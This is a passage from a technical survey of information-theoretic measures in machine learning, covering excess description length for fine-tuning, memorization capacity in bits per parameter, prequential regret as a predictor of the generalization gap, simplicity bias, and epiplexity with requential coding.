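Donoway and colleagues developed EDL to study fine-tuning, the further training of a model already trained on a large dataset. Fine-tuning may teach a model something new or only elicit an ability it already has. A low score before fine-tuning is compatible with both. The distinction matters for safety evaluations because someone with few resources could bring out a dangerous ability the model already has.

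The toy models suggest how to tell the two apart. If training only has to elicit one of a few behaviours the model already has, the first examples are enough to select it, and EDL per example falls from then on. If training has to teach many separate pieces of knowledge, EDL per example should first rise, as it does for the 1,000 concepts. Donoway and colleagues report both patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, in models from the Llama, Qwen and TinyStories families with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. When they taught a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand, a task that had shown the teaching pattern changed to the eliciting pattern, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

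*Bits That Count* extends the comparison to reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large share of a model's maximum performance. The intervention is stronger evidence than the shape of a curve, which can have other causes. For example, a model that has to learn to write "The answer is" before each answer quickly gains some EDL at the start that is unrelated to its ability at the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise counting only the bits for the answers.

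Another difficulty is that EDL depends on the speed of learning. Suppose two training runs end with exactly the same network, but one learns more slowly because its learning rate is a tenth as high. Its predictions during training are worse, which increases its prequential codelength, regret and EDL. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a feature because the two procedures differ in how efficiently they use the data, but two identical networks cannot contain different amounts of information. Similarly, switching saved 10,700 bits on CIFAR-10, which would lower both the regret and the EDL by that amount for the same final network. Both quantities are better read as measures of the learning process than of the content of the network it produced.

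For elicitation, a two-part code offers a check that does not depend on a baseline. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. As with the random subspaces, Alice only has to send the parameters' values. At 32 bits each, 100 values take 3,200 bits, so the change to the model contains at most that much information, however slowly training found them. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, which raises the limit to tens or hundreds of thousands of bits.

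### How many bits do language models memorize?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure stored data from the final model alone, without a prequential code. They wanted a definition that does not depend on the training algorithm, because outsiders often have only the finished model. They also wanted to exclude what a model can work out for itself. For example, a model that gives the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it rather than memorized it from a training example.

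To exclude such cases, they compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the data. If the reference gives a text x the probability p_ref(x) and the trained model gives it p(x), the trained model has memorized

log₂ 1/p_ref(x) − log₂ 1/max(p(x), p_ref(x)) bits

of x. This is the number of bits that Alice saves on x if Bob has the trained model as well as the reference, and she may use whichever predicts x better. Morris and colleagues call it unintended memorization.

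The definition resembles the identity between regret and EDL. If we ignore the maximum in the formula, the sum over the training set is the reference model's loss on the training examples minus the trained model's loss on them. The reference model's loss replaces the network's own test loss. For the three networks in the table, with the true probabilities as the reference, the sum is 33,200 bits for the random labels, zero for the rule, and 7,200 bits for the rule with noise. Overconfidence on new inputs doesn't change these figures, because the calculation doesn't use the trained model's predictions for new inputs. But the method doesn't measure the 2,500 bits it took to learn the rule.

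Morris and colleagues first ruled out generalization by using random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits and each sequence 704. They trained small transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on datasets of different sizes, for a million steps each. The models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount memorized levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took the highest amount as the model's capacity. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, this was about 25 million bits, enough for some 35,700 sequences.

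Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers. Individual models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94, with an average of 3.51. Training with 32-bit numbers raised the average only to 3.83, so the extra precision stored very little. Since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data, each result is a lower limit on what the architecture could hold.

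Other experiments have found different values.

| Source | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | about 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in text | 2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 to 0.83 |

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, count a fact such as the capital of the USA as stored if the model can use it flexibly, and they still found 2 bits per parameter after rounding the parameters to 8 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies Morris and colleagues' procedure to another family of transformers. Its lower estimate of capacity comes from a straight-line fit to models of six widths, and its higher estimate comes from a line forced through the origin. Capacity per parameter therefore depends on the architecture, the data and the training, and the figure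 of 3.6 bits does not hold for all transformers.

Donoway and colleagues mention a different kind of limit for methods that fine-tune only a few parameters. These methods fall behind full fine-tuning when EDL exceeds roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, or 1 bit per trainable parameter for teaching. The teaching threshold is of the same order as the storage capacities, but the comparison is loose because EDL counts only information that generalizes and rises when learning is slow.

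On real text, measured memorization depends on the choice of reference model. Morris and colleagues used deduplicated 64-token pieces of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. One reference was a model of the same size as the one being measured, trained on the entire collection. The other was whichever model predicted the evaluation text best, which could be much larger. Relative to this stronger reference, memorization first increased with the size of the training set, then decreased as the small model began to learn general patterns and predicted the text less well than the reference did. A stronger reference leaves less for the small model to improve on, so measured memorization falls even though the small model is unchanged.

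The reference models' training data included that of the smaller models, so anything a reference model had memorized doesn't count as memorized by the trained model. This lowers the estimate of memorization. The maximum in the formula raises it, because two models of equal quality will each predict some texts slightly better than the other by chance, and the formula counts the texts where the trained model does better without subtracting those where it does worse. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 bits per text, this adds about 0.8 bits per text, even for texts the model has never seen. A real code would also need up to one bit per text to tell Bob which model to use. These errors are negligible when a model has stored hundreds of bits of a text, but not when it has stored only a few.

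Morris and colleagues conclude that language models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize. In their experiments, test loss got worse as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved rapidly once the information exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can no longer store examples separately has to save space by using what the examples have in common.

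A network does not always have to fill its capacity before it generalizes, though. At 3.5 bits per weight, the reduced Inception network could store almost 6 million bits, about 35 times as many as the CIFAR-10 labels contain, yet it classified most new images correctly. The 3.5-bit figure comes from transformers and may be too high for an image classifier, but even at 0.8 bits per weight the network could store eight times as many bits as the labels contain.

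Large language models are at the other extreme. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If 3.6 bits per parameter also held for a model of that size, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. It could still have memorized some passages word for word, as long as it stored almost nothing about most of the others.

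## Does the codelength predict how a trained network behaves?

The reduced Inception network could store far more bits than its labels contain and still classified most new images correctly, so capacity is a poor guide to performance on new data. Yang and colleagues propose the prequential regret as a better guide. They support this proposal with a theorem about the description length of the trained weights, a bound on test errors, and measurements on 639 networks.

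### A bound on the description of the weights

Finzi and colleagues note that the regret of a two-part code is never smaller than the model part. The regret is the length of the model part plus the extra length of the data part from not using the best-fitting model, and that extra length cannot be negative.

A prequential code has no separate model part, and Blier and Ollivier argued only informally that its length includes a description of the trained network. Yang and colleagues make this precise by asking how predictable the final weights were. Let X be the inputs, Y the list of labels and θ the final weights, stored at finite precision. The true probability of the labels is P(Y|X). Training on them produces θ with probability T(θ|X,Y), which is 1 if the seed is fixed. Averaging T(θ|X,Y) over label lists drawn from P gives T(θ|X), the probability of ending up with θ before the labels are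 known.

A code based on T(θ|X) describes the weights in log₂ 1/T(θ|X) bits. If training is random, Bob gets log₂ 1/T(θ|X,Y) of them back by the bits-back argument. The theorem states that, on average,

regret ≥ description length of θ + KL(P‖Q_preq),

where Q_preq is the distribution behind the prequential code. The KL term is the number of extra bits that Alice needs because Bob doesn't know P at the start. The theorem has one condition:

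Q_θ(Y|X) ≥ T(Y|X,θ).

The left side is the probability that the final network gives to its training labels. The right side is the probability that someone who knew X, P and the training procedure would give to those labels after seeing the final weights.

The proof is short. Leaving out X, which appears everywhere, the regret is log₂ Q_θ(Y)/Q_preq(Y). By the condition, replacing Q_θ(Y) with T(Y|θ) cannot increase it. Multiplying and dividing by P(Y) then gives

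regret ≥ log₂ T(Y|θ)/P(Y) + log₂ P(Y)/Q_preq(Y).

By Bayes' rule, T(Y|θ)/P(Y) equals T(θ|Y)/T(θ), whose logarithm is the description length of θ. The average of log₂ P(Y)/Q_preq(Y) is KL(P‖Q_preq).

### The rule is in the other term

This description length assumes a receiver who already knows P, the true probability of every label. If the inputs determine the labels, the receiver can work out every label, repeat the training and obtain the weights without any message, so the description length is zero however complex the rule the network has learned.

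The three networks from the previous section show what the bits in the codelength encode. We assume that, for the two networks trained on random or noisy labels, those labels can be recovered exactly from the weights.

| Training labels | Regret | Description length of the weights | KL(P‖Q_preq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33,200 | 33,200 | 0 |
| Rule | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Rule with noise | 9,700 | 7,200 | 2,500 |

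The description length counts the stored noise, and the 2,500 bits spent on learning the rule are all in the KL term. A two-part code instead puts the rule in the model part and the noise in the data part. The theorem therefore does not show that the regret bounds the length of what a network has learned, as a two-part code measures it. If P described someone who knew only that the rule was one of 2⁶⁰ equally likely ones, up to 60 bits would move into the description length.

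Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when many lists of labels lead to the same weights, because the labels are then uncertain even given the weights. They acknowledge that it fails when a network underfits, or when it memorizes so strongly that the labels can almost be identified from the weights. They cannot check the condition directly, because T has no formula for a real training procedure. But with a fixed seed, changing a single label changes the gradients, and usually changes at least the last digits of some weights. Two lists would then rarely give identical weights, so the labels could be identified from the weights even if the network had not memorized them in the ordinary sense.

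In that case T(Y|X,θ) is close to 1, and the condition requires a training loss close to zero. The same is true whenever the inputs determine the labels. The CIFAR-100 networks in the experiment are unlikely to reach such a low loss, because Yang and colleagues trained them with label smoothing. A network that matches the smoothed targets exactly assigns each true label a probability of 0.901, for a total loss of about 7,500 bits on 50,000 labels.

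Because T(Y|X,θ) is at most 1, a violation can make the inequality wrong by no more than the final training loss. Replacing the regret with the full prequential codelength makes the inequality always hold, but that version is almost trivial, because weights cannot contain more information about the labels than the labels themselves do.

### From description length to test errors

Blum and Langford (2003), in *PAC-MDL Bounds*, pointed out that several standard guarantees about test error depend on the number of bits Alice needs to send the labels to someone who has the inputs. They used this to derive a general bound for any method that labels all m + n examples, split at random into m training examples and n test examples.

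Banerjee and Langford (2004), in *An Objective Evaluation Criterion for Clustering*, explain the bound with coloured balls. Suppose Alice fixes a labelling before the split, and it turns out to make a errors on the training set and b on the test set. If training examples are red balls and test examples are blue, the errors are a + b balls drawn at random from m red and n blue ones. The chance of drawing at least b blue balls is

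Bucket(m, n, a, b) = Σ_{t=b}^{a+b} C(n, t) C(m, a+b−t) / C(m+n, a+b),

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t things out of n. If this chance is tiny, the labelling would have needed remarkable luck to do so much better on the training set.

Alice may pick her labelling after seeing the training labels, so the bound divides the permitted risk δ among all labellings. A labelling with an L-bit description gets a share of 2⁻ᴸδ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of test errors is at most b_max, the largest b for which Bucket(m, n, a, b) is at least that share. With 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples, a 60-bit labelling with no training errors makes at most 62 test errors, with 95% confidence. If the description takes 1,000 bits instead, the limit is about 700, which is worse than guessing if the labels are binary.

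### What the bound permits for networks

The shares have to be settled before the split, but T(θ|X) depends on which inputs ended up in the training set. Yang and colleagues therefore describe a network by naming the split as well as the weights. There are C(m+n, m) equally likely splits, so each description's share shrinks by a factor of 1/C(m+n, m). For deterministic training, the share in their theorem is

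δ / (2 C(m+n, m)) × 2^(−2 E[regret]/δ).

The following check does not appear in their paper. Set b = n, so that every test label is wrong. Only the term with t = n is left in the sum, and

Bucket(m, n, a, n) = C(m, a) / C(m+n, a+n) = C(a+n, n) / C(m+n, m) ≥ 1/C(m+n, m).

The share in the theorem is smaller than 1/C(m+n, m), because δ/2 is less than 1 and Yang and colleagues assume that the regret is not negative. So b = n qualifies whatever the regret and the number of training errors. The theorem is true, but it implies only that a network cannot make more test errors than there are test examples.

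A contrived learner could store its training labels and give a wrong answer for every other input. If each input determines its label, specifying which examples were used for training is enough to describe the resulting network, and every possible split produces a network that gets all its test labels wrong. A guarantee that covers every network with a description of this length must therefore allow for 100% test error.

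Yang and colleagues' bound for random training has the same weakness. It limits the divergence between the error rate on the training set and the error rate on all the examples together. Suppose a network makes no errors on m = 15,000 training images but mislabels all n = 10,000 test images. The divergence is then 0.74 bits, but the term for specifying the split is enough to bring the limit to 1.62 bits. With no training errors, the limit is too high to rule out this outcome for any m and n, because log₂ C(m+n, m) is at least m log₂((m+n)/m).

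In the appendix, Yang and colleagues prove that their distribution over splits and weights is valid, but don't evaluate either bound. The limitation they mention is that the guarantee covers only a finite, fixed test set.

Even without the penalty for the split, the deterministic bound would be too weak to exclude anything. Its proof multiplies the regret by 2/δ, or 40 at 95% confidence, to get from an average regret to a statement about a single training run. With the same numbers of images and no training errors, the regret would have to be below about 607 bits, or 0.04 bits per label, for the bound to exclude anything. The shortest CIFAR-10 code described above takes 0.64 bits per label, and nearly all of that is regret if the final network fits its training labels.

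### How well the regret tracks the generalization gap

The experiments do not depend on these theorems. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images and 99 networks on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100. They computed each prequential codelength with 40 blocks, then compared the regret per label with the generalization gap (test loss minus training loss). They also measured the gap in classification errors.

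The CIFAR-10 settings came from earlier work on the information bottleneck, the idea that a good network discards information about its inputs that it doesn't need to predict the labels. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) proved that discarding this information is one way to control the generalization gap, though not the only one. Their theory also accounts for how much the network's internal processing depends on the training data. Without that correction, a network could memorize its training set and still appear to have compressed its inputs.

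Yang and colleagues took the figures for the other measures from that paper. Their comparison uses the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only their rankings.

| Measure | Pearson, loss gap | Pearson, error gap | Spearman, loss gap | Spearman, error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
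| Information in the weights about the training set | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Information in the layers about the inputs | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Weights and layers combined | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize the comparison with the information in the weights because it is the only other measure here that concerns the model alone. They attribute the weak correlation of the information in the weights to the estimation method, which fits a normal distribution to a very large number of weights, so the result is evidence more against the estimate than against the quantity itself. In the rankings by loss gap, the regret is only slightly ahead of the information in the layers.

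On CIFAR-100, the correlations between the regret and the gap also exceeded 0.9. The other measures have no results there because their computation did not finish within 48 hours.

### Why a high correlation was likely

The regret per label is the loss gap plus EDL per label, where EDL is the measure from *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Yang and colleagues are therefore correlating the loss gap with a quantity that includes it. The correlation would be 1 if EDL per label were the same for every network, and 0.92 if EDL per label varied independently of the loss gap with a standard deviation 42% as large. The error gap is not part of this sum, but it usually rises and falls with the loss gap.

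The calculation works without the test set because the prequential code keeps testing the network on labels it has not yet trained on. The other measures in the table have no access to such labels. With 40 blocks growing from 100 to 15,000 images, the last block has about 1,800 images, and the network that encodes them has trained on all the others. Its average loss on this block is an estimate of the test loss. Subtracting the final training loss would give a simple estimate of the gap, without the other 38 rounds of training. Yang and colleagues do not include this estimate in their comparison, so we can't tell whether the rest of the regret improves on it. The prequential code does have one advantage over an ordinary held-out set, since the final network can train on every label.

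The evidence is also less varied than the number of networks suggests. The 540 CIFAR-10 networks cover only 27 settings, which are the combinations of three depths, three batch sizes and three strengths of the penalty on large weights. Each setting has 20 runs with different seeds and subsets of images. The CIFAR-100 networks cover 33 settings with three runs each, and 28 of those settings use the same architecture and differ from a common baseline only in dropout or the weight penalty. Dropout and the weight penalty are both meant to narrow the gap, so they can change the gap and the regret together.

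*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) set a stricter standard, under which an ideal measure ranks any two networks in the same order as their gaps. The Kendall correlation measures how often this holds. Between the regret and the loss gap on CIFAR-10 it is 0.68, which corresponds to about 84% of pairs. A measure may do well over a whole collection of networks because one setting, such as batch size, dominates. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) therefore also varies one setting at a time and averages the resulting Kendall correlations. Yang and colleagues report only correlations over the whole collection, without confidence intervals.

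It is also unclear how many networks the CIFAR-10 correlations include. The appendix limits them to networks with training accuracy above 85%, but according to the checklist at the end of the paper, they cover all 540. Both can be right only if all 540 networks exceeded 85%.

### Which feature does a network learn?

Data often contain several regularities that predict the same labels. Photographs of water birds, for example, tend to show water, so a network can classify many of them by the background. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, uses codelengths to predict which regularity a network will rely on.

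Suppose a model takes L bits to describe and has an average loss of ℓ bits per label on new data. A two-part message for N labels then takes about L + Nℓ bits. Plotted against N, this is a straight line that starts at L and rises with slope ℓ. A simple feature that predicts the labels poorly has a low, steep line. A complex feature that predicts them well has a high, shallow one. The complex feature gives the shorter message once N exceeds

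(L_complex − L_simple) / (ℓ_simple − ℓ_complex).

Suppose that colour matches the label 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits per label, and that shape determines the label completely. If the colour rule took 20 bits to describe and the shape rule took 2,000, the shortest total description would switch from colour to shape at about 2,440 labels. A more accurate shortcut would delay the switch. If colour matched the label 90% of the time, it would leave only 0.47 bits per label, and the switch would come at about 4,220 labels.

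Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The digits came from EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST. They coloured each digit red or green and assigned each image to one of two environments. Red stood for the larger digits in one environment and the smaller digits in the other. In their first scenario, three quarters of the images came from the same environment, so colour was an easy but unreliable clue.

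In another scenario, the environments were equally common and colour alone was useless. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so a network using only the digit's shape could get at most 85% right. But a strip of pixels at the edge of each image carried one of 50 random patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment, interpret the colour and predict even the flipped labels. Shape was now a simpler clue than the patterns, but a less accurate one.

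To measure L for a feature, they shuffled the other features and trained networks on growing numbers of examples. They defined L as the prequential codelength minus the loss of the final network, so a feature counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. To measure ℓ, they tested the same networks on the original data. They also included networks from earlier points on each learning curve, which had only partly learned a feature and so had a smaller L and a larger ℓ. At each N, the theory predicts that a trained network will use the same feature as the model with the shortest total codelength.

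They then trained small networks with two hidden layers from scratch on the original data, at many dataset sizes. They used the ordinary loss with early stopping and a mild weight penalty. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured how far accuracy fell.

With little data, the networks in the colour scenario relied on colour, a shortcut, and with more data they switched to shape, the intended rule. In the pattern scenario, the networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes, and with more data they switched to a lookup table of memorized patterns. The table gave the shorter message because the same patterns recurred in new images. It would fail in an environment with different patterns, while the rule about shape would still work.

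Marty and colleagues repeated the experiment with different amounts of noise and different numbers of patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a Pearson correlation of 0.976. A correlation alone would not reveal predictions that were all too high by the same factor, but the plotted points also lie close to the line where the two are equal. As predicted, noisier colours brought the switch to shape forward, and a larger set of patterns should delay the switch away from shape. (One figure caption describes the latter effect the other way round, against both the text and the formula.)

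This is a stronger test than the correlation with the generalization gap, because the switching point is not a term in the predicted quantity. The researchers measured L on data with a single useful feature and ℓ on the original data, then used these values to predict which feature fresh networks trained on the original data would rely on. The values and the behaviour both come from the same kind of network, so part of the finding is that features a network learns quickly in isolation are also the ones it learns first when others are present. The experiments don't explain why training on the ordinary loss should favour the shortest message.

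The theory predicts an abrupt switch from one feature to the other, but the networks changed gradually and used both for a while. Marty and colleagues considered only models that use separate sets of features, and somebody has to list the candidate features before the theory can predict which ones a network will use. They also suggest that pretraining reduces the codelength of complex features, which would let a network adopt them with less data. Their networks all started from random weights, so that prediction remains untested.

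## What changes when the learner has limited computing power?

Suppose Alice's labels came from a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string that looks like coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the string has a million, she can send Bob the seed and the program in perhaps a few thousand bits. The string is therefore almost as simple as a million zeros, measured by the length of its shortest description. But a network trained on the first half will predict the second half no better than chance, so its prequential code will save nothing over the uniform code.

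Modern cryptography relies on the assumption that such generators exist. A generator is secure if no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a tiny advantage, ε. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length. Equivalently, no polynomial-time program can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but they do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

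### A two-part code with a time limit

Finzi and colleagues keep the two-part code but allow only models that run within a time limit T. A model is a program P that can compute the probability of any given string, and draw random strings from its distribution, in at most T steps. Let X be a random string of n bits, such as the generator's output for a random seed. Among the allowed programs, P* is the one that minimizes

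|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E averages over X. The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, written S_T(X). The average number of bits that P* needs for the data is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). In machine learning X stands for a whole dataset, and a conditional version covers the case in which Bob already has the inputs.

Three sources of a million bits show how the definition works.

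| Source | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | a small constant |
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 1 | about 1 | a small constant |
| Pseudorandom generator, 256-bit seed | 256 | about 1,000,000 | a small constant |

For n coin tosses, a program of short length c gives every string the same probability, so the two parts together take at most n + c bits. The data part cannot fall below the Shannon entropy of n bits, so the model part takes at most c bits. For the alternating strings, a short program gives each of the two strings a probability of one half, and only the first digit remains to be sent.

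The third row is a theorem. For every polynomial time limit,

n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε.

The proof reuses the counting argument for random labels. Any fast model can be used to test whether it would shorten a given string by at least t bits. Coin tosses pass this test with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ, so pseudorandom strings pass it with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε. Adding these probabilities for t from 1 to n limits the average saving to about 1 + nε bits. If n is a million and ε is one in a billion, nε is a thousandth of a bit. The data part therefore takes up nearly the whole message and leaves almost nothing for the model.

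This holds only if the seed is random. If X were one fixed output of the generator, a program could contain the seed and use it to print X. The epiplexity would then be 256 bits plus the length of the generator, and the entropy would be zero. The program would be allowed because the definition limits how long a model may run, but not how long it might take to find the model.

Defining the measure for single strings would not help. Finzi and colleagues show that simply adding a time limit to sophistication makes it constant for every string, because an interpreter that stops after a set time can always serve as the model, leaving everything specific to the string in the data part.

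### How much structure can the theory guarantee?

None of the three sources has high epiplexity. If one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. The proof uses strings made of m random bits x followed by F_K(x), the output of a scrambling function with a secret key K. A fast model that stores the key can predict F_K(x) exactly. A counting argument shows that, for at least one key, no model of log₂ m bits or fewer gives as short a message.

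This guarantee is very weak. For a trillion bits of data, the key has about 200 billion bits, but the theorem only rules out models of up to about 38 bits. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic growth is far below what they estimate for natural data. The proof also doesn't identify which key works. The "structure" is itself a random key, because epiplexity counts whatever a fast model has to store to make its predictions, whether a rule or a useful table.

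### Reading epiplexity off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all fast programs, so the practical estimates consider only neural networks. Sending the weights directly would take too many bits, so the program instead performs the training run that produces them, and its running time includes the training. Training N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and applying the network to the M tokens of the dataset takes another 2NM.

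The simpler estimator uses the prequential regret of one ordinary training run, in which every batch is new, as the model part. This regret is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. Training and test loss nearly coincide when every batch is new, so it matters little which one is used as the baseline. The data part is the final loss on held-out data, scaled to M tokens.

The loss never falls on coin tosses and falls almost at once on an alternating string, so the area is small in both cases. The area is large only if the loss keeps falling for a long time.

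This way of separating structure from noise is heuristic. It takes the information in the network and its training data together, then subtracts what the data add once the network is known. The result equals the information in the network if both quantities are lengths of shortest programs. The measured codelengths can only overestimate those lengths, so their difference may be too large or too small. The identity also fails under a time limit, so a program of the estimated length that produces the network might need far more time than the training run did.

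### Requential coding, step by step

The requential code needs no subtraction, because its message describes only the student network. *Requential Coding*, which shares three authors with the epiplexity paper, gives the full procedure:

1. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a student network and a shared random seed. The seed makes both copies generate the same numbered list of candidate batches.
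2. Alice also has a teacher network, which trains on real data. She picks a candidate from the list in such a way that her picks follow the teacher's distribution.
3. She sends the number of that candidate, and Bob regenerates the batch from the seed.
4. Both train their students on the batch. Alice trains her teacher on more real data, and they repeat the process.

The number is short when teacher and student agree. If they agreed completely, Alice could use the first candidate on the list. If the teacher always produced the letter A and the student produced it one time in eight, she would have to go about eight places down the list, and a number that size takes about 3 bits to write. This equals KL(teacher‖student), the divergence between the two networks.

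Alice also has to mark where each number ends. On average, a message takes at most

KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits.

If a batch of 524,288 tokens has a divergence of 0.01 bits per token, the KL term is 5,243 bits and the rest is at most 30 bits. The student's description length is therefore close to the sum of the divergences over the whole run. On a plot, it is roughly the area between the student's and the teacher's loss curves on real data.

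To keep the teacher only slightly ahead of the student, *Requential Coding* smooths the teacher by averaging its recent weights. It also occasionally replaces the teacher with a copy of the student, which it trains on real data until the copy matches the old teacher's loss. The new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was. These steps don't lengthen the message, because Bob never needs the teacher.

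For networks with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, the code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the full prequential code, which also has to send the data. Its total length was less than 4 bits per weight. The code describes the student rather than the teacher, and its length can only grow during training, even if the student later forgets something Alice sent.

Because this is a valid code for the weights, it can support a guarantee about new data. One experiment used text with a 96-character alphabet, for which the uniform code takes 6.58 bits per character. With 2 billion training characters, the upper limit on the expected loss fell from 2.18 to 1.99 bits as the networks grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. The guarantee applies to a slightly smoothed version of the student's predictions. Unlike the bounds Yang and colleagues derived from the prequential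 regret, this guarantee rules out most of the possible range of losses.

### Do the two estimates agree?

Finzi and colleagues compared prequential estimates, which are computed from the loss curve, with requential estimates on cellular automata, two kinds of tasks with hidden information, and natural data. The prequential estimates were larger, but the two correlated well, particularly within each group. The researchers warn that this correlation may not hold elsewhere. Requential estimates took 2 to 10 times as long to compute in their experiments, so the researchers recommend prequential estimates for rough rankings and requential ones for the most accurate figures.

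The two description lengths may agree because both depend on how similar training runs progress, so their agreement does not show that either is close to the length of the shortest fast program.

### Choosing the model size and the training data

The definition requires the shortest message that fits the time limit, so each budget has its own best combination of N and D. For very large budgets, the loss-curve estimate implies that the best training set is as large as the dataset to be encoded. Suppose a little more training lowers the final loss by δ bits per token. The data part then shrinks by Mδ, but the line under the loss curve also drops by δ along its entire length, which adds Dδ to the model part. More training therefore shortens the message as long as D is less than M. With less computing power, the best D is normally smaller.

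Finzi and colleagues trained networks of many widths and depths and plotted the total codelength of each run against the number of operations it used. The lower edge of these curves gives the shortest code for each compute budget. This edge is jagged when the number of runs is limited, so they smoothed it and kept one point per run. They list the fixed architecture, the training method and imperfect settings as other sources of error, but doubt that these would reverse a clear ranking of datasets.

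### Same rule length, different structure

Cellular automata are a clean test because their rules are all the same length. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify the rule. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to take the state of a 64-cell row and predict its state 48 steps later.

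| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | low | low |
| 30 | Chaotic | near maximum | low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | medium | high |

The networks learned the first rule quickly, made no progress on the second, and kept improving on the third. Without a time limit, the three rules would look alike, because a short program computes every final row exactly.

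In another experiment, networks had to predict 32 cells after four steps of rule 30, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The loss settled at one bit per hidden cell, which is the theoretical minimum. The computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and epiplexity also increased. Generating the data only requires running the rule and deleting a few cells, but predicting them requires working out which starting rows fit the cells seen so far. A good predictor can therefore need a longer program than the one that generated its data.

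### Text and images

The same measurements on natural data covered 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, although images contained the most total information. More than 99% of that information was random detail, such as exact pixel values. *Requential Coding* later added two controls, random strings and simple repeating strings, and both scored far below images and text.

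For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues use published scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls with model size and data:

loss = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β.

E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and the other constants are fitted for each kind of data. With unlimited computing power the middle term vanishes, and the area under the loss curve becomes

S = β/(1−β) · D₀^β · M^(1−β).

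Inserting the constants they list, for a trillion tokens of each kind, and converting to bits gives the following values.

| Data | Epiplexity (billion bits) | Time-bounded entropy (billion bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2,660 |
| Images, 32 × 32, raw | 5.0 | 3,330 |
| Images, 32 × 32 learned tokens | 13.9 | 4,800 |
| Video, learned tokens | 7.5 | 1,660 |

These figures are extrapolated from laws fitted to much smaller runs. They also compare equal numbers of tokens, and a learned image token represents a whole patch, so a trillion of them cover more pictures than a trillion pixel values do. Text has the highest estimate because its loss falls slowly as data accumulate. A slow decline raises the loss-curve estimate whether the cause is that there is much to learn or that learning is inefficient, and EDL has the same limitation.

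All these comparisons use a single pass over the data to limit memorization. When *Requential Coding* repeated the same 100 million tokens for several passes, the student's description kept growing, but its guarantee for new data worsened after about the first pass. The description includes memorized details as well as structure, so its length isolates structure only if the network has little opportunity to memorize during training.

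### Does higher epiplexity mean better transfer?

A network may be able to reuse what it has learned on a different task. If so, data with more epiplexity should often make better training material, even when the network predicts them less well. Finzi and colleagues tested this with chess games written in two orders. One version gave the moves and then the final board, which is easy to work out from the moves. The other gave the board first, so the network had to infer which moves might have led to it. The second order had higher entropy and higher epiplexity, but the difference disappeared at small compute budgets.

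They then trained networks of 10 million weights further on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. On difficult chess puzzles, which consisted of move sequences, the two orders led to similar accuracy. On judging which side was ahead, with nine possible answers, the board-first network was clearly better. But this task presents a board and asks for something that depends on it, which is the format the board-first network had practised. Familiarity with the format could therefore explain the result just as well as a richer grasp of the position.

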